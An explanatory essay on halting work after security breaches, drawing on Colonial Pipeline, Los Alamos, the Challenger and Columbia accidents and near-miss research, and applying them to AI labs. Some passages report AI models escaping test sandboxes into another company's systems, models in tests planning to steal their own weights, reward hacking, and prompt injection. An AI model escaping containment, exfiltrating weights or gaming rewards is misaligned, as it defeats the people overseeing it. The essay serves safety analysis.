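# Why organizations keep working after a serious security breach, and what would make AI labs stop

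## What does it mean to carry on after a serious breach?

When an organization discovers that an intruder has got past its defenses, it has to decide which work to stop and which to continue. Many organizations fix the weakness and continue nearly all their other work, while a few stop far more than the part that failed. They tend to decide in the first hours, before they know how extensive the damage is. Companies that build advanced AI models face the same decision, with the added difficulty that the intruder may be one of their own models.

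Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline on May 7, 2021, after a ransomware attack. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), which the company's chief executive gave to a congressional committee, an employee found a ransom note on the office network just before 5:00 that morning. Criminals had encrypted the company's systems and wanted payment for the key. The employee told the control center supervisor, who ordered the shutdown. Staff began closing the line at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were closed. Nobody yet knew where the attack had started, or whether it had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Panic-buying and fuel shortages followed. The company ran some local lines by hand within hours, but it didn't begin returning the whole system to service until the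 evening of May 12. The stated reasons for the shutdown are the company's own, since Blount was defending the decision before lawmakers.

### The terms

A *security breach* is unauthorized access to systems or data, whether by an outsider, an employee or an AI model. The earliest evidence of the Colonial breach is from April 29, when the intruder logged in with an employee's username and password, Utility Dive reported.

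*Containment* means closing the route that a breach used and isolating what it affected, while other work goes on. Colonial did this when it shut down the old remote-access profile that it believed the attacker had used. A *halt* is a deliberate stop to work that could otherwise continue. Closing the pipeline was a halt because Colonial's staff, not the attackers, stopped the fuel.

People often don't distinguish between containing a breach and stopping work. Blount described the shutdown as a way to contain the damage. The US government's standard guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding, which a total shutdown also does. The distinction is worth keeping because a company can truthfully report that it has contained a breach without having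 stopped anything its staff were working on.

A *restart condition* states what someone must show, and to whom, before halted work may resume. When Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does research on US nuclear weapons, stopped work in 2004, a federal official had to approve restarting every activity above the lowest risk level. Colonial's condition was looser. The company scanned its systems, inspected its pipeline and restarted once it was satisfied.

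A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or one last safeguard. Four months before that stoppage at Los Alamos, for example, a mobile crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed the workers, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit for Congress.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system is acting outside the limits its developer set, and the developer does not know or cannot promptly stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its models.

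Experts disagree about where loss of control begins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says it begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in writing on AI or in older safety-critical industries. Some definitions require that nobody has a clear way to regain control, while others allow for recovery. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. A definition with a low threshold is more useful for studying a company's choice to stop, because the company can only make that choice while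 stopping still works.

A *pre-commitment* is a rule, adopted before an event, that fixes what people will do when it occurs and leaves them worse off if they do otherwise. After the July incident, OpenAI adopted something close to one. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the company expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, they might have kept investigating while the work continued. OpenAI announced no penalty for ignoring the rule, so it doesn't fully meet the definition.

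### How much stops

Halts come in very different sizes. Los Alamos went through most of them within two weeks in July 2004, and GAO's chronology gives the dates. From the narrowest to the widest:

1. One task. A laboratory cancels the single experiment in which something went wrong.
2. One system or facility. On July 9, Los Alamos stopped many operations with nuclear materials at one site, Technical Area 18, after discovering a violation of a safety requirement there.
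3. One class of work. On July 15, with two classified computer disks missing, the director stopped all work at the laboratory that involved removable classified media.
4. All work of the kind that failed, wherever it goes on. On July 23, the Deputy Secretary of Energy ordered every office and facility in the department that used such media to stop using them until it had counted and secured them.
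5. The whole organization. On July 16, two days after a laser partially blinded a student, the director suspended operations across the laboratory.

Even the widest halt did not stop all work. Activities that were critical to the mission or needed to keep the site safe and secure could continue under special federal oversight, and some explosive tests for weapons programs ran throughout. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and rated 341 of them low risk, 25 moderate and 18 most hazardous. Most low-risk work had resumed by the middle of August, and the most hazardous activities resumed between October and the following February.

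An organization that says "we responded" may have cancelled one job or shut down for months. To tell which, a reader needs to know what stopped, what kept running, for how long, and who agreed to the restart.

The Los Alamos case also shows how much a wide halt can cost. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while the federal agency overseeing it gave $370 million as an upper bound. GAO trusted neither figure because the laboratory had not tracked the hours its staff spent on the stoppage. The two disks had never existed, and staff had only recorded bar codes for them, according to Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The halt still turned up more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which the laboratory had to address before work could resume. But GAO counted at least three serious incidents after the halt began in which people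 had again ignored procedures.

### Four reasons for carrying on

Organizations keep working after a breach for at least four reasons. These call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart from outside.

An organization may carry on because nobody there knows about the breach. Colonial's intruder had been inside for eight days before the ransom note appeared. Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), suffered a similar attack a week after Colonial's, and Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* reported that the HSE had overlooked several signs of the intruder beforehand. More often, an organization knows about only part of a breach. Nelson and colleagues rank judging the size of an incident among the hardest parts of responding to it, and they warn that a superficial search can let an intruder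 stay indefinitely in systems that nobody checked.

People may also know about a breach and think it minor. Sometimes they are right, because most alerts are harmless. The danger is that they make a habit of judging each new sign harmless, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accuses AI companies of this habit. It says that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), the companies replied that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. The site campaigns against building superhuman AI, and the page does not show that those replies were false when the companies gave them, since a contrived test can mislead. To settle the matter, one would need to know whether anyone had said in advance which result would count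 as serious.

A third possibility is that people know about the breach and take it seriously but lack the authority to stop work. Blount testified that everyone at Colonial, down to the operators in the field, already had *stop-work authority*, a standing right to halt an operation that looks unsafe. The company had no plan specifically for ransomware, as KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reported, yet it stopped in little more than an hour. Many organizations restrict who can make such decisions. Nelson and colleagues advise writing down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may reserve the decision to close critical services. That is reasonable for a hospital network, but it means the person who first sees the problem has to wait for a decision from someone who hasn't seen it.

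Finally, the people in charge may know about the breach, have the power to stop, and judge that stopping would be worse than carrying on. That judgment can be sound or self-serving, depending on whose losses they count. A company bears all of its own lost revenue but may bear very little of the harm that a continuing breach does to people outside it.

| Reason for carrying on | Evidence that would point to it | What might change the outcome |
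|---|---|---|
| People do not know | No alert, or an alert that nobody connected with a breach | Better monitoring, and a route for passing on what it finds |
| They think it minor | Someone saw the sign and rated it low | A threshold for "serious" that they set beforehand |
| They lack authority | Someone wanted to stop and could not, or was unsure who could | Stop-work authority |
| They judge that stopping costs more | A decision-maker weighed the two | Different costs, or an outsider with power to order a halt |

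Several of these can be true of one organization at once, because "the company knew" may mean only that one engineer knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signals. That wording fits any of the first three rows.

### When carrying on is right

The HSE detected the attack at 4:36 a.m. on May 14, 2021. It switched off all of its computer systems to limit the spread, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. It also cut the national health network off from the internet. A review of the attack by the consultancy PwC (2021) found that these steps removed the attacker's access. Doctors and nurses also lost access at once to patient records and every other HSE system. Of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals, 31 cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack. HHS, the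 US health department, put the full recovery at four months.

But the hospitals stayed open, and vaccinations that the attack had not affected went ahead. The HSE shut down its computers and kept treating patients as well as it could. Stopping care too would have been absurd, as it would be for an electricity company to black out a region while it investigated an intruder in its billing system.

Carrying on is right in these cases because people outside the organization depend on the service that day and have no substitute for it. The argument is weaker where nobody does. If an AI lab stops training a model that it has not released, it loses money, time and perhaps its place among competitors, and whoever would have benefited from the model waits longer. Those losses and delays are real, but no patient goes without treatment that day as a result. Customers may rely on the lab's public products,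 but the lab can keep those running while it halts its research.

### How a frontier lab trains and tests a model

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model is a neural network, which is essentially an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pre-train a model by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Whenever the network gets something wrong, the training software adjusts the weights. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet fitted to any particular use.

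The fitting happens during post-training, much of which now consists of reinforcement learning runs, where the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it toward whatever earns reward. In mathematics or programming, a program can check the answers, so the model can practice on a vast scale. But if the model earns reward by finding the answer key, training strengthens its tendency to look for answer keys. OpenAI and others call this reward hacking.

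Many tasks require the model to run code, edit files or install software. It does this in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with no internet access for some tasks. A sandbox is built from ordinary software, so it can have flaws like any other security barrier.

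Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their requirements. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers may leave off protections that the public version will have, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 tests. A lab may therefore be running its most capable model with its weakest safeguards months before release.

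*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to the paper, the model and the employees who use it during this period often have access to the lab's own code, training systems and security controls, and hardly anyone outside the lab can check what is happening.

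In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that testing a product before its release makes sense when the danger comes from customers using it, as with cars or toys. But a powerful AI model can do harm before release, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training.

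The narrowest halt in a lab ends a single test run. A wider one shuts down the sandbox service that many runs share, or suspends all tests of hacking ability. A still wider one stops all work in which models act through tools, and the widest stops all training and internal use. As METR observes, a lab that stops using a model prevents the harm that use would have done, but even then the weights still exist, and without strong security a thief can take them.

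## How do warning signs come to be treated as normal?

Diane Vaughan developed her account of the normalization of deviance from the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers and managers had learned over years to accept damage that the shuttle's design did not allow for.

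She found that the same cycle repeated from flight to flight. A part behaves in a way its designers had ruled out, which signals danger. Engineers acknowledge the signal, analyze it, and conclude that the shuttle can tolerate the damage. Managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies and returns safely. That flight then becomes part of the record of what is normal. When worse damage appears, the engineers compare it with the damage they accepted last time instead of with the original design. Each step is small and has a reason, so nobody ever has to decide to abandon the old standard.

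### How NASA's limit moved

Two solid-fuel boosters, each built from segments, helped lift the space shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup for the first. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

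The first warning sign came in a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown, when the joint bent open under pressure instead of closing tighter. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the bending would cause much trouble, and it was still arguing with Marshall in 1985 about how much the joint bent. By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but an official signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

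| Flight | Launch date | Worst O-ring damage | What reviewers made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 12, 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the next flight's reviews |
| 41-B | February 3, 1984 | Erosion 0.040 inches deep, with similar damage in a second joint | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D | August 30, 1984 | Erosion 0.046 inches deep, and the first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" |
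| 51-C | January 24, 1985 | Erosion 0.038 inches deep, hot gas past several first rings, heat damage to a second ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B | April 29, 1985 | Erosion 0.171 inches deep in a first ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inches in the second ring | A formal launch constraint, which a manager then waived |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, up to 0.039 inches deep | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

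After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. Marshall staff recorded that the damage was no reason to hold back future launches. The tolerable amount of erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inches.

The damage on flight 51-B was almost twice that supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one had never sealed. He and Thiokol blamed the leak test, saying its pressure was too low to expose a bad ring, and they raised it. But both Thiokol and NASA knew that the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch,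 the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent.

Mulloy also imposed a launch constraint, which in principle barred further flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for every flight from then on, including Challenger's last. In an appendix on these reviews, the Presidential Commission traces how the wording changed from "acceptable" erosion in March 1984 to "allowable" that September and "within experience base" a year later. By then damage was routine, and O-rings came back burned, heated or sooty from 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last.

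### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was 26°F. On the coldest launch so far, flight 51-C, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineers met on the afternoon of January 27, and at 8:45 that evening they presented their case by phone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

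Witnesses described the rest of the call to the Presidential Commission. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the damaged joints, admitted he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed at about 11:00, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

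Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening it had found itself trying to prove that the launch was unsafe. Years of accepted damage made that hard to prove. A flight at 75°F had also leaked gas past a ring, so temperature seemed to make no difference. But the managers had compared only the flights with damage. If they had included the undamaged flights, which were already in the files, they would have seen that the joints between segments had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched, and one of them failed.

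### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, names two other conditions that kept anyone from reversing the slide. One is what she calls a culture of production. NASA needed to meet its launch schedule to secure its annual funding from Congress. It still grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the schedule had no room for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Mulloy expressed this pressure on the eve of the Challenger launch, when he objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule at the last minute and that NASA might have to wait until April to fly.

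The other condition is structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. NASA's launch reviews had four levels, and officials at each level relied on the one below for their engineering analysis. In February 1985, Thiokol's findings on flight 51-C filled an 18-page briefing that named low temperature as a concern, but the version that reached headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature. The officials who made the launch decision did not know about the constraint, its six earlier waivers or the previous night's argument. Safety staff might have caught the problem, but they depended on NASA's managers for money and authority and could not run independent tests.

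Specialists knew the O-rings were being damaged, but at least some of the people who flew on the boosters did not. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring "the secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of it. Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the problem, and that the issue was how they defined the risk, therefore seems too strong.

Her most contested claim is that nobody at NASA broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, as Psych Safety summarizes it. She argues that following procedure even reassured people, because they believed that once they had taken every required step, they had done all they could. The record supports much of this, but NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the commission found that Marshall had not done so. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer asked for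 the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, though it was still unsolved. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." This doesn't prove that anyone knowingly gambled, but it does show people getting around a safeguard that was meant to force a decision.

### How foam became a maintenance matter

On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes just as it had normalized burned O-rings before the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the report applies her theory again rather than testing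 it independently. However, the history of the foam strikes is detailed enough to judge separately from her theory.

The original specification required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. NASA had always expected to replace some tiles after each flight and had budgeted for it, so it handled the foam damage as part of those repairs. In June 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off near the strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA logged an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, though nobody had dealt with the cause of the foam loss.

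The labels grew milder over the following decade, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report shows. In 1990 NASA staff were calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how soon a shuttle could fly again. In 1992 it was an "accepted risk", and in 1993 it was "in-family", or within past experience. In October 2002, a large chunk of foam gouged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging another anomaly, but managers assigned an "action" instead, with a deadline that slipped until after Columbia's flight. They also had a launch date to meet for a new section of the International Space Station. The briefing for the next flight argued that foam had never endangered a shuttle and that experienced workers had applied it. It also wrongly stated that the design of that part of the tank had not changed.

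After foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. As before the Challenger launch in 1986, the people who were worried had to prove the danger.

Engineers wrote a series of alarmed memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but the board found no similar series about foam before Columbia. A company that waits for its own experts to protest may never hear from them, because they may have got used to the problem too.

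### Two other accounts of drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied an accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Over three years, each unit had adapted the written rules for working together to its own needs, and the helicopter crews were using a different radio frequency and identification code from those the fighter pilots expected. These habits did no harm while the units had little to do with each other. When the units suddenly depended on one another, each assumed that the others still followed the original plan. Snook called this slow departure from written procedures "practical drift".

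NASA's managers signed off on each new limit, so people's work still matched the written procedures. An auditor who compared that work with the current manual would miss this drift, though the same check would catch the kind Snook describes, where people stop following the manual. To find NASA's drift, the auditor would have to compare the work with the original limit.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In it, an organization works inside three boundaries: it goes broke if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the organization toward the third, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. Backup defenses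 can make this drift harder to notice, because nothing visible happens when one fails and another holds, as on flight 51-B, when the second O-ring held after the first had failed.

Rasmussen's model explains why organizations drift in a particular direction, but not how people justify each step to themselves, which Vaughan examines. Rasmussen's model suggests that organizations should measure how much safety margin they have left, and Vaughan's work suggests that they should also ask who decided the margin was enough, and on what evidence.

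### Objections

Warnings look obvious to anyone who knows the outcome. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers thought the flights were safe. Vaughan tries to avoid hindsight by reconstructing what people saw at the time. Some signals were mixed, since flights without O-ring damage followed flights with it. Others seemed weak because they came from freak conditions, such as record cold in Florida, and others were so frequent that they became routine.

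That is a fair account of the early years, but people could recognize some of the later warnings without hindsight. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the failure could kill a crew. Critics can also guard against hindsight by writing before the outcome is known. In observations that SpaceRef published, some reviewers of NASA's preparations to fly again after Columbia conceded that they had the benefit of hindsight about decisions since 2003, but they warned before the next launch that the old organizational problems persisted. On that flight, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle.

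Critics can also object that the concept fits any accident. Vaughan extends the pattern to Enron, drug use in professional sport and the abuse of prisoners in Iraq. Her best defense is that NASA did stop, sometimes for months, when a fault was clearly connected to losing a shuttle. So the theory predicts only that people will normalize ambiguous problems that the system keeps surviving. It also requires evidence of an original standard, a signal that violated it, a decision to accept the signal, and later decisions that relied on that one. If people knew they were breaking a rule and concealed it, fraud is a better explanation.

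Selection bias is a harder problem, because researchers usually look for normalized deviance after a disaster, and nobody has counted the anomalies that organizations accepted without coming to harm. Vaughan acknowledges that less is known about organizations that began to normalize deviance and then recovered. Finding the pattern in a company is therefore a reason to examine its decisions more closely, but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

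The last objection is that blaming systems and cultures excuses managers who knew what they were doing. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, records that the presidential commission thought managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Columbia board insisted that individuals remain accountable, but added that replacing them would not solve NASA's problems. There is some evidence for that, since NASA went on to accept foam strikes after the managers responsible for the Challenger decisions had moved to other posts or retired early. Still, the theory explains the years of small decisions better than the final ones. Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and knew that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. Marshall's director testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers were opposed, so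 a fuller report from one person might have stopped the launch.

### When the signal is a breach

NASA recovered its boosters after nearly every flight and could measure the erosion to a thousandth of an inch. A company that discovers a security breach seldom has such exact measurements and, like Colonial Pipeline, may have to act before it knows how far the intruder got. Unlike the hot gas that caused the erosion, an intruder can also return with a better method, or do no damage for now to stay hidden. A run of harmless intrusions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a run of successful flights, and NASA drew the wrong conclusion even from its flights. Experiments on near misses have found that people tend to take comfort from such a run anyway.

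An AI model doesn't have to be hostile to leave its sandbox, but it may try many routes, and a more capable successor may find ones it missed. When staff receive an early alert, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, they can therefore infer little from the absence of visible damage about what the next model will do.

A breach is in one respect easier to judge than erosion, because someone either had permission to enter a system or did not, and there is no equivalent of 0.090 inches. But people can still change what counts. They may decide that an intrusion doesn't count because it reached only a test machine, and later that one on a production machine doesn't count because the machine held no customer data. A written, dated definition of a serious breach would at least make such changes visible.

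In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI vendors are already starting to treat warning signs as normal. He describes a growing reliance on the output of language models, which are unreliable, especially when they act as agents. The models may fail to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting commands in a web page or email that the model will read. Vendors still let models take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies relax their precautions or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. In a blog post about the essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care before an attack did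 serious economic damage.

In both cases people treated past survival as proof of safety, so the comparison with NASA is strong on that point. It is weaker on the standard that people departed from. NASA's design ruled out erosion, but an AI vendor may never have promised that its model would resist planted commands. In that case, the vendor is departing from a general security principle, that software should not act on untrusted input. To show that a particular AI company had normalized the risk, an investigator would need its approvals in order, as the commission had NASA's review charts, and would have to check whether each approval relied on the one before it.

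## Why does escaping harm make people less willing to stop?

People tend to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it, so they credit a risky decision that turned out well by luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Dolan (2019), on the psychology news site PsyPost, reported research suggesting that outcome bias leads pilots to learn the wrong lessons from close calls.

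In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as well as the successful one, and clearly better than the one who failed, even though chance had helped avert the failure. Dillon and Tinsley call this a lost opportunity, because nobody questions the manager's decisions and the organization learns nothing from them.

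In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving when bad weather threatened its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The student participants' payoffs depended on the game, which gave them some reason to choose carefully, though the stakes were lower than in a real mission.

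Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. OHS Online's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes later studies of floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

### What a harmless outcome says about the danger

A harmless outcome is evidence of safety, but often weak evidence. Suppose a company thinks its defenses are equally likely to be sound or weak. The invented figures below give the chance of each kind of month.

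| What happens in a month | If defenses are sound | If defenses are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 80% |
| An intruder gets in, and only luck prevents harm | 1% | 10% |
| An intruder gets in and does harm | 1% | 10% |

Bayes' rule updates the company's odds that its defenses are sound by multiplying the old odds by the chance of the observed event if the defenses are sound, divided by its chance if they are weak. The old odds are 1 to 1. If the company notes only that the month ended without harm, the new odds are 99 ÷ 90, or 1.1 to 1, and its confidence rises from 50 percent to 52 percent. Ten such months would bring it to 72 percent, provided that the threat stayed the same and each month was an independent test.

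But if the company knows that an intruder got in and that luck prevented harm, the calculation is 1 ÷ 10, and its confidence should fall to 9 percent. A month with real damage would lower it just as much, because in this example only luck separates a near miss from real damage. Counting a near miss simply as a month without harm is a mistake because it ignores the failed defense.

Taking comfort from a safe outcome is sometimes reasonable. If weak defenses led to harm in 80 months out of 100, a single harmless month would raise the company's confidence in its defenses to 83 percent. How much comfort to take depends on how often weak defenses would have produced the same result, which people seldom ask. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021) attributes risky choices after near misses to this kind of neglect, in which people focus on the details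 of the case and overlook how often such cases go wrong.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply updating their estimates in this way, but concluded that the participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. *Close encounters*, Dillon's later summary of the research, also attributes the effect to a weaker sense of danger. If that is right, showing people the correct probability may not be enough to make them stop.

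### Lucky or resilient

The same near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimated the next danger and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise.

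Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as evidence of safety and "vulnerable" if they take it as evidence of danger. If trees happen to shield a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place, or that the next slide will destroy it. The wording of an incident report could lead readers to either view. The same breach might be accurately described as "the attacker reached no customer data," which suggests resilience, or "nothing stood between the attacker and customer data," which suggests vulnerability.

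People differ in how readily they see near misses as signs of vulnerability, and their setting also matters. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, built from the answers of 298 people recruited online. The questionnaire also predicted how they would respond to a disaster scenario. A study of NASA co-written by Peter Madsen, a business professor, found that the agency recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

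Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for a hurricane that then missed them. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they left for the next storm. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* cites several studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call, and others that found the opposite. The experiments therefore show that escaping harm can make people bolder, but not that it usually does.

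### Landing when the rules forbid it

Aviation provides a large body of evidence from real decisions about whether to make a small halt when a written rule calls for it. Airlines set limits for an approaching aircraft's path, speed, rate of descent and readiness to land. If the aircraft is outside those limits below a set height, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must usually go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, recommends setting that height at 1,000 feet when pilots are flying by instruments and 500 feet when they can see their way.

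Crews hardly ever obey it. According to Blajev and Curtis's (2017) report for the foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews continue 95 to 97 percent of those to a landing. Newer American data are similar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022), which drew on flights from 2015 to 2018, found that crews abandoned 3 percent of unstable approaches and only 16 percent of egregiously unstable ones.

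To find out why, a consultancy called the Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots for the foundation. Some had both continued an unstable approach and gone around in the past five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to recall one event or the other. This makes it less likely that the two sets of answers differ only because cautious and bold pilots described different events.

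Perceived risk made the biggest difference. On a six-point scale for how risky or unmanageable the instability was, pilots recalling a go-around gave it 4.20, while those recalling a landing gave it 2.36. Conversation in the cockpit also mattered. Across the whole survey, 56 percent of those who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Company pressure mattered little. Both groups rated its influence close to the bottom of the scale, and few pilots said their company reprimanded anyone for going around.

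So most of these pilots had the authority to stop and knew they were outside the limits, but thought the problem was minor. Many also thought the limits were unrealistic. They believed an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at about 500 feet.

Outcome bias may have affected the survey's answers, because pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier, on average, and already knew how the flights had ended. Most of those who landed reported a normal landing, which may have made the approach seem safer in memory than it had felt at the time. Even so, they tended to agree that they should not have continued. Crews across the industry still make the same decision.

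### What made crews comply

A couple of airlines told the foundation that their crews complied nearly 100 percent of the time, so the usual rate is not inevitable. Nobody has established what those airlines do differently. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found that compliance varied greatly between airlines and called for research into whether training, culture or something else explained the difference.

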